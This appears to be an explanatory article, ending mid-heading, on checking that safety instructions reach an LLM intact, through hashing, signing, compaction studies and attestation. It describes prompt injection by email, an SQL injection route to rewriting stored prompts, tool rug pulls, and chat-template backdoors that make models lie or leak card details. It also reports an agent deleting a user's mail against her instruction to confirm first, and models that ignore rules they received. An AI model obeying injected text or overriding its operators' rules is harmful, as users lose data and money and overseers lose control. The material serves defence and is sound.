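# Checking that safety instructions reach the model intact and keep their authority in LLM applications

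## How an application assembles what the model reads

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Companies build applications on LLMs, such as customer-service chatbots, coding agents, and assistants that read and answer mail. The company that runs an application, its operator, steers the model largely by writing plain-language instructions about what it should and must not do. The application sends these instructions to the model in a prompt, along with whatever else the task needs. Many safety rules are instructions of this kind. Several pieces of software select, cut, rewrite and reorder text between where the operator stores these rules and where the model reads them.

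An operator can check the assembled text before the model reads it to see whether the safety instructions are the approved ones, whether they are still there after hours of work, and whether text from an outside party has been mixed in with them. These checks don't show whether the model will follow the instructions.

The example used throughout is an invented engineering company that gives its staff an email assistant whose instructions include the rule "never send mail outside the company domain". The assistant reads incoming mail, searches the archive and the company's documents, and writes and sends replies. One session runs for hours and makes hundreds of calls to the model. At three in the afternoon, an employee asks it to sort the mail that has come in since lunch and send the finance team a summary.

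### From stored text to a single sequence

OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for developers who build on the company's models, describes each request as independent and stateless, so the model sees earlier messages only if the application sends them again or the provider stores them and adds them back. The code that manages this is part of the harness. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) use that word for all the code that operates between model calls, including the code that runs tools, assembles the prompt, shortens the history, and reads and writes memory. They cite measurements in which the choice of coding harness changed the number of tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40, with the same model.

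For the three o'clock call, the harness first fetches the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, from a file or a database. It then adds definitions of the tools, which are programs the model can call through the harness, in this case to search, read and send mail. Next it adds the day's history, with the employee's earlier requests, the model's replies and the text of every email the model has opened. It also adds any company documents it has looked up that seem relevant, and puts the new request last.

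Each piece goes into a message, and each message has a role, which labels its source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's guidelines for how its models should behave, defines five roles: system for messages from OpenAI, developer for messages from the operator, user for messages from the end user (and as a catch-all for data), assistant for the model's own output, and tool for whatever a program returned. The operator's system prompt goes into a developer message on OpenAI's platform, while many other models take it in the system role. The application sets these labels, so a developer can send "assistant" messages that the model never wrote. Faulty code can also mislabel text. If the harness copies a stranger's email into a developer message, the email arrives with the operator's authority.

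A chat template, a formatting recipe that comes with the model, joins the list of messages, in order, into a single string, with special markers to show where one speaker stops and the next begins. A tokenizer then cuts the string into tokens, the words and pieces of words that the model processes. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which makes a widely used library for running open models, formats the same short conversation for two models trained from the same base model. One template puts instruction markers around each user message but not around the replies, while the other puts a speaker label before every message. Hugging Face warns that these models would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. If the string lacks the marker that opens the model's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

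So the operator's rule and the stranger's email end up as tokens in one sequence. The model can tell them apart only by the markers around them, their position and their wording. Training teaches it to treat text after one marker differently from text after another, but commands have no separate channel. An ordinary chat template adds only markers. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) lists "instructional segment embeddings" among the proposals for strengthening the distinction. These attach a signal to the tokens to show what sort of text they belong to.

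With a hosted model, the provider also does some of the assembling. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, when a request includes tools, the programming interface (API) for its Claude models constructs a new system prompt. This contains a sentence about the available tools, then formatting instructions, the tool definitions, and finally the operator's own system prompt. The operator's mail rule therefore comes after the tool definitions, and whoever writes a tool's description is writing part of the system prompt. OpenAI may also insert system messages without the developer's knowledge. The assembled prompt is the complete text for one call, including all such additions. An operator can inspect what its harness sends to a hosted model, but the model may read more than that.

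An application can lose an instruction by failing to resend it. OpenAI lets a developer chain requests, so that each new request refers to the previous response and OpenAI supplies the history. A developer message in the first request stays in that history, but instructions in the separate top-level field apply only to the request that supplies them. If the mail assistant's programmers put the rule in that field on the first request and then rely on the chain, the second request will not include the rule.

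### What happens when the text no longer fits

A model can handle a limited number of tokens per call. This limit, the context window, covers the output as well as the input, and for some models also the reasoning tokens they generate before they answer. The harness has to keep room free for all of that. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, a study of how rules go missing during assembly, writes the space that remains as a subtraction:

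effective budget = context window − fixed overhead − reserved output

The fixed overhead consists of system and developer text, tool definitions and the final request. Santos-Grueiro defines pressure as the material competing for space divided by the space available to it. In an invented example, the mail assistant has a window of 200,000 tokens. Overhead takes 15,000 and output takes 25,000, which leaves 160,000. By three o'clock the emails, search results and earlier replies total 320,000 tokens, so the pressure is about 2 and the application has to drop half of the day's text.

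The crude remedy is truncation, which drops part of the history, usually the oldest, and leaves the rest unchanged. According to OpenAI's reference documentation, quoted in a post in the developer-forum thread *Conversations API*, one value of the truncation setting drops items from the beginning of the conversation, while the default makes the request fail with an error. Anthropic's *Context windows* reports that Claude models from Sonnet 3.7 onwards return an error where older ones silently truncated. For a safety rule, an error is much better than silent truncation because somebody notices it. But the harness must then select what to leave out, and a poorly designed one can drop the rule just as silently. One gentler strategy in Anthropic's *Context editing* clears old tool results from the conversation on the provider's side, before the prompt reaches the model.

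Compaction replaces older history with a shorter version, usually a model-written summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a service in which the operator requests a summary or the API produces one when the input reaches a set number of tokens. The operator can keep the most recent turns word for word. Anthropic suggests a custom summarisation prompt for cases where the default summary "drops something a later turn needs". Shah and Kathrotia cite a test suite, ConPACT, on which summarisers kept on average only 17% of the constraints that users had set.

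OpenAI's guide to compaction describes a version that returns the condensed history as an encrypted item not intended for humans to interpret. An operator cannot open that item to check whether it still contains the mail rule. The practical answer is to keep the rule somewhere that compaction does not touch.

### Whose instruction prevails

An email assistant reads many instructions, because much business mail consists of requests, so it needs an order of priority called the instruction hierarchy. McCauley and colleagues distinguish this from plain instruction following because it concerns which of two sources the model should follow when they conflict. OpenAI puts the fixed rules of its *Model Spec* at the top, followed by system messages, developer messages, user messages and, at the bottom, default guidelines that context alone can override. Tool results and text quoted inside other messages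 have no authority, and the model should ignore instructions it finds there unless it has higher-level instructions to do otherwise. The instruction channel consists of the system and developer messages, whose content the model should treat as authoritative.

If the employee in the example asks the assistant to send the figures to a private address, the assistant should follow the operator's rule instead. If an incoming email makes the same request, the model should treat the request as having no authority. OpenAI trains its models to follow this order, but says its production models do not yet fully reflect the specification. The hierarchy is a trained tendency, so a model may not follow it on a given call.

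Prompt injection exploits that weakness with text that makes the model follow an instruction its author had no authority to give. In the direct form, the author types the text into the conversation. For example, an employee writes that management lifted the domain rule this morning and that the assistant should disregard it. In the indirect form, the text arrives in documents or tool results that the model reads. For example, a stranger sends an ordinary enquiry with a line below the signature telling the assistant to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. The stranger needs no account with the application, and the employee may never scroll far enough to see the line.

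### Four ways for the rule to fail

The rule may be wrong before the application calls the model. Someone may have reworded it while tidying the stored prompt, or a deployment may have picked up last month's draft, so that it now reads "avoid sending mail outside the company domain". Even if every later step works correctly and the rule reaches the model in full and in the right role, a model that follows it exactly may still send mail to anyone when it sees a good reason to.

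A correctly stored rule can still fail to reach the model intact. Santos-Grueiro describes three ways this happens. In eviction, the rule is removed entirely, for example when a harness shortens the history by cutting the oldest items first. In semantic weakening, a summary replaces the rule with a similar but more permissive statement, such as "the user prefers internal recipients". In misbinding, the wording survives but is attached to the wrong object. For example, a summary might record that replies in one thread must stay inside the company, leaving other threads unrestricted. Whether a rule survives depends largely on where the harness keeps it. When Santos-Grueiro replayed real agent histories under growing pressure, rules in protected system-level positions survived throughout, while the same rules in the task history could disappear or weaken.

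This can happen without an attack, after a long afternoon of routine email. An outsider can also make it more likely. The attacker in Santos-Grueiro's threat model controls only the content that the agent processes, including its length, repetition and timing, and someone who sends very long emails fits that description. Those emails need not contain any instructions, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands would find nothing in them.

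A third possibility is that the rule arrives intact but the application adds text that conflicts with it. Suppose the harness extracts notes on how the company works from incoming mail and adds them to the prompt as another developer message. A supplier writes that the company domain now includes the supplier's own, and the note appears below the rule with the same rank. Under OpenAI's ordering, a later instruction supersedes an earlier one at the same level, so a model that follows the hierarchy could well set the original rule aside. A check only for the rule's presence would still pass. The failure is that outside text entered the instruction channel, where a model better trained in the hierarchy gives it more weight.

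Finally, the model may send the mail even when it has the right rule and the instruction channel contains nothing improper. It may follow the injected line in the stranger's enquiry, yield to the employee's insistence, or misjudge what counts as outside. McCauley and colleagues built scenarios in which a lower-priority source contradicts a higher-priority one and ran 32 model configurations through them five times each. The configurations upheld the higher-priority requirement in 32.9% to 97.8% of cases, averaged with equal weight for each kind of requirement. The models received the requirement in these scenarios, so when they failed, it was because they did not act on it.

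### Integrity and obedience

The first three failures concern integrity, meaning whether the right text arrived in the right place with no unauthorised text of equal rank next to it. The fourth concerns obedience, meaning whether the model acts on what arrived. The evidence suggests that neither reliably indicates the other. McCauley and colleagues found that models disobeyed rules they had received. Santos-Grueiro tested whether missing rules lead to bad behaviour, holding the model, tools, budget and type of assembler fixed while varying the surrounding material. The test produced no unsafe action proposals in 90 trials, and Santos-Grueiro concludes that a missing rule does not by itself establish unsafe behaviour. The mail assistant, for example, could lose its rule at noon and still send nothing outside the company until five because nobody asked it to. An operator who watched only the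 outgoing mail would not notice that the rule was missing.

The two properties need different tests. A pre-inference check runs on the assembled prompt or its parts before the harness calls the model, and it can run on every call. Shah and Kathrotia divide such checks by whether they need a model. Deterministic checks compare hashes (short fingerprints of a text) or match strings, and add almost no overhead. Only a model can judge whether a summary still expresses a rule in other words, and this requires an extra call. The judging model also reads untrusted text, so it too is exposed to prompt injection.

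An operator has to stage conflicts between parts of a prompt and check the outputs to find out how the model ranks them, because inspecting the prompt won't show this. This takes many trials, so in practice it is an offline test, run before release and again whenever the model or the prompt changes. The test produces a rate, such as following the domain rule in 97 of 100 staged conflicts. That rate is useful for judging the model, but it is little help in determining whether the model followed the rule in any particular call.

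An action check runs after the model has answered. Ordinary code reads the proposed command and blocks the email if the recipient's address is outside the company domain, whatever the prompt contained. Santos-Grueiro explains another advantage of checking at this point. Before the model runs, nobody knows what it will propose, so a check on the prompt has to cover every rule that could apply to any available tool. If the assistant can send, delete and archive mail, the prompt must contain the rules for all three. Once the model has proposed sending a particular email to a particular person, code can determine exactly which rules apply.

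This makes the sentence in the prompt nearly unnecessary for the domain rule. But code needs something definite to compare. If the company also tells the assistant not to pass on what one colleague has written about another, there is no address to match, and the operator again depends on the text reaching the model and the model acting on it.

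## Confirming that the instructions are the approved ones

Tracking the mail rule through a long session is of little use if the assistant started with the wrong rule. The operator wants to confirm that the harness is about to send the exact wording that someone at the company approved. Software usually does this by comparing hashes of the two texts. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a text of any length into a 256-bit digest, which programs usually print as 64 characters. The same text always produces the same digest, but replacing "never" with "avoid" produces an entirely different one. Nobody has found a practical way to construct two texts that share a digest.

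For the mail assistant, the check runs as follows:

1. A reviewer reads version 14 of the system prompt and approves it.
2. The release software computes the digest of that version and stores it where the mail assistant can read it but cannot write.
3. Immediately before each call, the harness takes the system prompt from the request it is about to send and computes the digest again.
4. The harness compares the two digests.
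5. If they differ, the harness does not call the model, and it alerts whoever is on duty.

The fifth step makes the check fail closed, so the assistant stops instead of carrying on with unapproved instructions. Because a hash function works on bytes, the assistant will also stop for everyone after a harmless change, such as an editor adding a trailing space or changing the line endings. The usual remedy is to put both copies into one standard form before hashing, with the same character encoding and line endings. That form should stay strict, because if it dropped punctuation, for example, someone could change the meaning of a rule without changing its digest.

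MissyLabs' *Prompt Drift Detection* documents a working component of this kind, which records digests of the system prompt and tool definitions when a session starts and verifies them before every call. If they don't match, it logs an audit event, and the surrounding software can then halt, alert the operator or restore the earlier prompt. This detects changes during a session but doesn't confirm that the prompt was approved, because the reference is whatever prompt the session started with. If somebody edits the stored rule between sessions, the next session records the edited rule and every later comparison succeeds. The component also passes any unregistered prompt, so a programmer who misspells an identifier disables the check without noticing.

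### The Lilli case

The second step, storing the digest out of the application's reach, matters because applications often keep their prompts in an ordinary database. In March 2026 CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, reported in *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* that its software agent had gained read and write access to the production database behind Lilli, the consultancy McKinsey's internal assistant. The agent found 22 addresses in Lilli's programming interface that required no login. One stored users' search queries and copied the field names from each request straight into a database command. The agent could reach the data by writing its own commands into the field names, a technique called SQL injection. According to CodeWall, Lilli's system prompts were in the same database, so a single update command could have rewritten them without a new release of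 the software.

CodeWall does not claim to have changed a prompt. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) reports 95 writable system prompts, which is a stronger claim than CodeWall made. CodeWall counted 95 configurations across 12 types of model and listed them among its agent's findings beyond the database.

McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), published two days after CodeWall's post, confirmed the vulnerability and said the company had fixed it within hours. It also said that an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party accessed client data. The statement did not mention the prompts, so CodeWall is the only source for the claim that an attacker could have rewritten them. However, CodeWall's founder told The Stack, a technology news site, that McKinsey's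 team had proofread and amended the post before publication. The security analyst Edward Kiledjian, in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), finds the route of attack plausible but points out that CodeWall published no screenshots or working attack code. He also disputes the claim that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail", since a company that logs database changes or keeps versions of its configuration may well notice one.

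If CodeWall is right about the database, a digest stored beside the prompts would have been useless, because an attacker could have replaced both. Checking the prompt against a digest kept in a separate system with separate credentials would have stopped the next call. Logging the digest with every call also lets the operator establish, after a breach, which answers, if any, the model produced under an altered prompt. Wharton advises companies to ask which answers were affected after an incident, and to keep earlier versions so that they can roll a prompt back.

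### Text that changes on purpose

If the mail assistant's system prompt includes today's date and the employee's name, its digest changes every day and differs between employees, so no single reference digest will match. It is better to hash the fixed segments separately and give each variable field a schema that defines the values it may take. If the application computed a new reference every morning instead, it would be approving its own prompt.

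| Part of the prompt | Text in this call | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed segment 1 | "You are the company's mail assistant. Today is" | Digest |
| Date field | "7 October 2026" | A valid date that agrees with the server's clock |
| Fixed segment 2 | "You are working for" | Digest |
| Name field | "Anna Berg" | The staff directory's entry for the account now logged in |
| Fixed segment 3 | "Never send mail outside the company domain." | Digest |

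The harness has to check every character of the prompt and the order of its parts. If it only looks for three approved segments somewhere in the prompt, an extra sentence between the second and the third will pass. One way to avoid this is to rebuild the prompt from the approved segments and the checked values, then compare the whole string with the one in the outgoing request.

A schema can let an added instruction through if its rules are too loose. For example, a rule that names consist of letters, spaces and commas would accept "Anna Berg, who may mail anyone", so the table takes the name from the staff directory instead of a profile that the employee can edit. The date is easy to check because only one value is correct on any day. A schema can do little to restrict a free-text field such as "notes from the department", so that text belongs in a message with less authority.

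### Signatures and what they need

Anyone who can write to the store of reference digests can approve a prompt. A digital signature instead limits approval to whoever holds a private key. The reviewer's software uses that key to compute a signature from the prompt's digest, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature matches the text and was made with the private key. The prompt and its signature can then be stored in an ordinary database, because an attacker who rewrites the prompt there cannot produce a valid signature without the private key. The harness needs a trustworthy copy of the public key to check the signature.

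Tretyakov (2026), in *System for Cryptographic Signing and Verification of Textual Inputs for LLM Agents*, proposes attaching metadata and a signature to any text sent to a model. A checkpoint verifies the signature against a list of trusted keys before the text enters the prompt. Ordinary code does this check, so the model doesn't have to recognise a mark itself, as it does in some other schemes. Tretyakov reports no test results.

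Whoever controls the private key can approve any prompt. Operators can keep the key in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request and never releases the key. This prevents copying, but anyone allowed to send the device requests can still get a bad prompt signed. If operators discover misuse, they have to revoke the key by removing its public half from every harness's trusted list, then sign the current prompts again with a new key. A harness that refreshes its list once a week will accept the attacker's prompts for up to a week after the key is revoked.

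Old versions are harder to catch because their signatures are genuine. Suppose version 11 of the assistant's prompt allowed mail to suppliers and version 12 removed that permission. If an attacker restores version 11, or a deployment script does so by mistake, the old prompt will still pass the signature check. This is called replay. To prevent it, the reviewer signs the application's name, a version number and perhaps an expiry date along with the text. The harness must also reject any version below a set minimum, and read that minimum from somewhere an attacker cannot change it. If the company later wants the old wording back, the reviewer signs it again under a new, higher version number.

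Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Tool Manifest and Digital Signing Solution*, use timestamps against replay in a signing scheme for tool requests. Their software writes each request in a standard encoding, tests it against policy rules, hashes it and signs it with a key in a hardware module. After verification, the request goes into an append-only log, which lets an auditor detect later alterations. They assume an attacker who can intercept, alter and replay messages, but who cannot break the hash function, forge signatures or extract the key. They bound the probability of a successful attack by a sum:

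P(attack) ≤ 2^(−λ) + ε/T + 2^(−κ)

The first term covers forged signatures and the last covers tampering with the log, where λ and κ measure the strength of the cryptography. If both are 128, each of these terms is about 3 × 10^(−39). The middle term, ε/T, covers replay, where T is the length of the period used to judge freshness. Longer keys don't reduce this term, so an operator with strong keys but a careless policy on old versions is still vulnerable to replay. Jamshidi and colleagues call the whole sum negligible in λ, but that follows only if ε/T is also negligible.

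A signature requirement might also have helped xAI, whose chatbot Grok answers questions on the social network X. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces a statement in which xAI attributed the behaviour to an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, and admitted that the change had bypassed its code review for prompts. xAI promised additional checks, a round-the-clock monitoring team, and publication of Grok's system prompts on GitHub, but did not explain who made the change or how. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports that an xAI co-founder had already blamed an employee's unapproved prompt change for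 an episode in February, when Grok briefly censored sources that discussed Elon Musk and Donald Trump spreading misinformation.

Code review does little to stop someone who can edit the running prompt directly, unless the production harness also rejects every prompt that lacks a reviewer's signature. Even that check might not have stopped the May change at xAI, because the person responsible may have had approval rights, and xAI has not disclosed enough to tell. If two people had to sign, an insider would at least need an accomplice or a careless colleague.

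### Tool definitions, rule files and templates

Like the system prompt, tool descriptions instruct the model, but the operator often doesn't write them. Many applications obtain tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tool servers. Whoever runs the server supplies the description and can change it later, an attack known as a rug pull. According to *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for securing MCP, users miss the change because the client typically doesn't fetch and verify the full definition again once they have approved a tool. The client also doesn't ask for new approval if the tool's name and version stay the same. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of MCP threats, found that clients still did not alert users to changed definitions, and *MCPThreatHive* (2026) traces the problem to the protocol's lack of version pinning for tool descriptions. *MCPGuard*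 (2025) describes a case that the security firm Invariant Labs disclosed, in which a modified tool appeared to supply a harmless fact of the day while sending the user's chat history to an attacker's phone number.

The same digest check works for tool definitions. The harness writes each tool definition, including its parameter descriptions, in a standard form and compares its digest with the approved one. If the definition of the mail assistant's search tool has changed, the harness withdraws the tool until someone has reviewed the new text. The reviewer needs software that displays unusual characters, because attackers can hide instructions in zero-width characters that people cannot see but the model still reads. If the reviewer approves such a description, the digest will match and the hidden instruction will reach the model on every call.

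The program behind a tool can also change while its description stays the same, in which case a digest of the definition may not change either. *ETDI* gives the example of an approved wallpaper tool that starts searching the user's documents for financial keywords and uploading what it finds, while its version number stays at 1.0.

Coding agents often read a file of project rules from the repository they work in, so anyone who can change that file can instruct the agent. An operator who gives such a file authority has to approve and hash it like the system prompt.

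Anyone who runs an open model should check its chat template too. Most templates are small programs with conditions and loops, and they run after the harness has finished with the messages. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered the templates of 18 open models by adding fewer than ten lines to each. When the user's message contained a chosen phrase, such as "please answer precisely", the template inserted an instruction ahead of the operator's system prompt. Without the phrase, it produced the same string as the original template.

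In one experiment, the hidden instruction told the models to give plausible but incorrect answers. With both the phrase and the altered template present, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. Either one alone changed it by less than two percentage points. In all four trials of another experiment, a shopping agent reached the checkout page, sent the customer's card details to the attacker and then completed the purchase normally. The altered files passed the automated security scans on Hugging Face, the largest distribution site for open models. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack that inserts its instruction after the system prompt.

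A digest of the operator's messages would have matched in all of these experiments. The operator therefore has to extract the template from the model file, read it and store its digest separately. Comparing the template with the original developer's is a good start, but differences are common. Developers usually release full-size models, and community members make the compressed files that most people run. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates across about 180,000 collections of such files on Hugging Face. Many differences are presumably harmless, and there is generally no record linking a template to its source.

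A few test conversations can miss an altered template, because it behaves normally until a particular phrase appears. A stronger check is to format every request a second time with an approved copy of the template and compare the result with the string about to enter the model. The operator cannot run this check on a hosted model, because the provider does the formatting.

### What outsiders can verify

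People who use an application usually can't inspect its harness, but they can read the system prompt if the operator publishes it. In April 2026 Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, called Anthropic the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts of its chat products. xAI also has a public repository of Grok's prompts, but an episode in July 2025 showed that publishing prompts can guarantee very little.

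Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that xAI traced Grok's antisemitic replies to an update in an upstream code path. xAI quoted some of the instructions it held responsible, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Willison noted that this text appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. xAI updated the prompt repository by hand, so readers could not be sure it matched what Grok was running. If the extra lines came from other code, as xAI's account suggests, a digest of the official prompt file would still have matched, and only a check on the outgoing request would have revealed them.

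Hardware can provide stronger evidence. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of memory that the processor protects even from the machine's own operating system. When a program loads there, the hardware records a measurement, essentially a hash of the program's code. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a report containing this measurement. A user elsewhere can verify the signature with the manufacturer's keys and compare the measurement with that of the approved program.

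*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses attestation to let users confirm that a developer runs the safety filter it advertises. The hardware measures a public program containing the filter, but not the developer's agent, which loads afterwards and includes the private system prompt. For each reply, the program obtains a signed report containing the measurement and a hash of the user's message and the reply. In simulations, verification detected all 10 changes to the filter code, all 100 changes to the report and all 100 changes to the reply. Filtering and generating replies took 25% to 38% longer than without the protected hardware, and the machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour as an ordinary one.

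This lets users verify the filter but not the prompt, which Jin and colleagues chose to keep private because developers treat it as proprietary. The signed report could also include a digest of the system prompt, which users could check against a published prompt. If the prompt is secret, an auditor could read it once and publish only its digest for users to compare. Because the agents in this experiment called their model through an outside API, the report would cover only what the program sent, and the provider could still add its own text.

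Attestation also depends on a trustworthy reference value. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can rebuild the programs that TEEs run, notes that most users lack the expertise to audit the source code and derive the measurement themselves, so they rely on values that skilled users publish. Even a correct value is evidence only about the software at launch, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains, and the user still has to trust the manufacturer's infrastructure. An attacker with physical access to the machine is another risk, which *TEE Anchor* (2026) addresses by having organisations vouch for their hardware.

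### What a matching digest leaves open

Approval doesn't guarantee that a prompt works well. In another July 2025 account, which Willison quotes, xAI explained that Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found a meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI responded by adding instructions for handling questions about Grok's identity. The earlier prompt could have matched its digest on every call and still produced the same answer. The mail assistant's rule may have a similar gap. If it covers email but the assistant can also share documents by link, the approved wording permits a leak that nobody considered.

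Similarly, a valid attestation report for a filter establishes that the filter ran, but the filter may still have missed unsafe content. Llama Guard 3, one of the filters that Jin and colleagues tested, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their evaluation.

The check also cannot distinguish a careful reviewer from a dishonest one. An insider with approval rights can weaken the mail rule, sign the new version and give it the next version number, and every harness will accept it. The signature still records whose key approved the change, which gives investigators a starting point.

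The digest also covers only the text that existed when the reviewer approved it. If the employee later tells the assistant not to write to the Hamburg office until a contract is signed, that instruction is in force, but it is part of the conversation and has no approved digest. The harness can drop it without changing the system prompt, so checking the digest would not detect the loss.

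## How truncation and summarisation remove safety instructions

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, wrote on X that she had told her OpenClaw agent, an open-source personal assistant, to confirm before acting, and had then watched it rapidly delete email from her inbox. Yue said that her large inbox had triggered compaction and that the agent had lost her instruction in the process. This has not been established, since an agent can also disregard an instruction that is still in its prompt.

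Yue's instruction, like the one about the Hamburg office given to the mail assistant, existed only in the conversation. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the incident and describes an experiment that tested whether compaction could produce such behaviour.

### One rule in three damaged states

Suppose the employee tells the mail assistant at 11 a.m., "Don't write to the Hamburg office until the lease is signed." By 3 p.m. the harness has compacted the morning's work. The table shows the rule intact and after each of the three kinds of loss that Santos-Grueiro distinguishes.

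| State of the rule | What the model reads at three o'clock | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | "Don't write to the Hamburg office until the lease is signed." | The assistant leaves Hamburg's mail alone |
| Eviction | A list of unanswered mail, with nothing about Hamburg | A reply to Hamburg looks like routine work |
| Semantic weakening | "Be careful when writing to Hamburg while the lease is pending." | A careful reply seems permissible |
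| Misbinding | "Don't write to the Hamburg office until the supply contract is signed." | The supply contract has been in force since last week, so the assistant writes |

Rewording a rule does no harm by itself. Santos-Grueiro calls a reworded rule sound if it permits nothing that the original forbade, so "no mail to Hamburg before the lease has both signatures" would be sound. A summary that says "never write to Hamburg" is also sound, but it makes the assistant less useful once the lease is in force, which Santos-Grueiro counts separately as a loss of availability.

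Misbinding is the hardest of the three to notice because most of the rule's text survives. Santos-Grueiro's experiments also provide weaker evidence for it than for the other two. The other studies mostly ask a judging model whether a summary still contains the rule. Wang and colleagues, for example, told the judging model to count a rule as lost if the summary omitted it or weakened it so much that a later model could not recover it. Their figures therefore cover eviction and severe weakening, but may count a mildly weakened rule as preserved.

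### How often summaries lose a rule

ConPACT, Wang and colleagues' test suite, measures how many user instructions survive a single compaction. It focuses on what they call side constraints, which restrict how the model may carry out a task without changing the task itself. They wrote 15 of these, including one that tells the model to draft emails and let the user send them. They inserted each constraint into the first user message of 50 histories of each of three kinds: agents using tools, long web-research sessions, and chats. Each history was about 100,000 tokens long. A compactor then reduced it to a few hundred tokens, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the constraint was still there. A human annotator checked 50 of these verdicts and agreed with all of them.

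The overall retention rate of 17% is the simple average of 24 results, one for each of eight compaction methods on each of three kinds of history. Five of the eight methods appear below. Anthropic's summary prompt is a general request for whatever would help continue the task, while OpenClaw's has a section for constraints and preferences.

| Method | Agents using tools | Research sessions | Chats |
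|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini, the only proprietary model in the set, kept about 50% of constraints on average, even though its histories were more than twice as long. The other six methods kept about 6% on average. The 17% figure therefore doesn't describe any one summariser, and even one model with one prompt can keep anywhere from under 7% to 98% of constraints.

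Wang and colleagues built their 100,000-token chats by joining an average of 128 separate conversations, and few people cover that many subjects in one session. A mail assistant that does one kind of work for one employee would probably do better. But they also tested 126 constraints that software users had written into real bug reports and feature requests. Coding agents worked on those reports and requests for about 100,000 tokens, and none of the six methods tried in this test kept more than 28.6% of the constraints.

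Longer histories made the losses worse. For agents using tools, retention fell steadily from about 90% at 10,000 tokens towards the figures in the table. The summaries stayed roughly the same size, so for the longest histories they had to cover ten times as much material, which left less room for each constraint.

A constraint's position also affected whether it survived. When gpt-oss-120b used OpenClaw's prompt to summarise the tool-using histories, a constraint survived in 36% of cases if it was in the first user message, 57% in the middle and 80% in the last. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the constraint's distance from the request for a summary, which comes at the end. When they halved the histories to 50,000 tokens, survival from the first position rose to 59%, while the last hardly changed. People tend to state safety rules at the start, where constraints survived least often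 in this test. Repeating a constraint helped, but most of the benefit came within the first ten repetitions.

Asking the summariser to preserve constraints only partly works. Adding an explicit request to Anthropic's prompt raised retention in the chats from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3, another open model.

The ConPACT researchers prepared the histories and then compacted them once. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), agents instead filled their context through their own work. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 had up to six hours to rebuild command-line programs from an executable and its documentation. The task text contained three rules against cheating: no copying of the original, no internet access, and an original implementation. Although the summary prompt included an explicit request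 for constraints that should persist, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65.

The model writes each summary from the previous one, so a rule left out of one summary is also missing from later ones. Part of the rise in omissions may instead reflect which models wrote the later summaries. The two GPT models compacted far more often than Claude, so they wrote most of the later summaries, and they also omitted more rules each time. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

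An operator could easily miss these losses. Salle and colleagues found that compacting earlier or later barely affected task scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the two models with context windows of about a million tokens. They explain that an agent that forgets its progress can reread its own files, whereas the rules existed only in the prompt. An operator who tracks only how many requests the mail assistant completes will see good numbers whether or not the Hamburg instruction survives.

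Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions between a person and an agent. They identified 269 instructions that were in force just before a compaction and found that the next summary omitted 19% of them, or 24.5% when a model from another company judged the summaries. The summaries omitted 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

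The losses of 19% in real sessions and 83% in ConPACT are not directly comparable because the two studies counted different things. ConPACT contains only constraints on how to proceed, which the researchers placed once, at the start, among unrelated material. In the real sessions, more than a third of the instructions described the product itself. Those sessions also came from Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, while most of the summarisers in ConPACT were open models. Safety rules mostly concern how to work and what to leave alone, so a loss of about a third per compaction is probably the better guide for a good commercial agent, although it is a rough estimate based on only 44 sessions.

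### Where the harness keeps the rule

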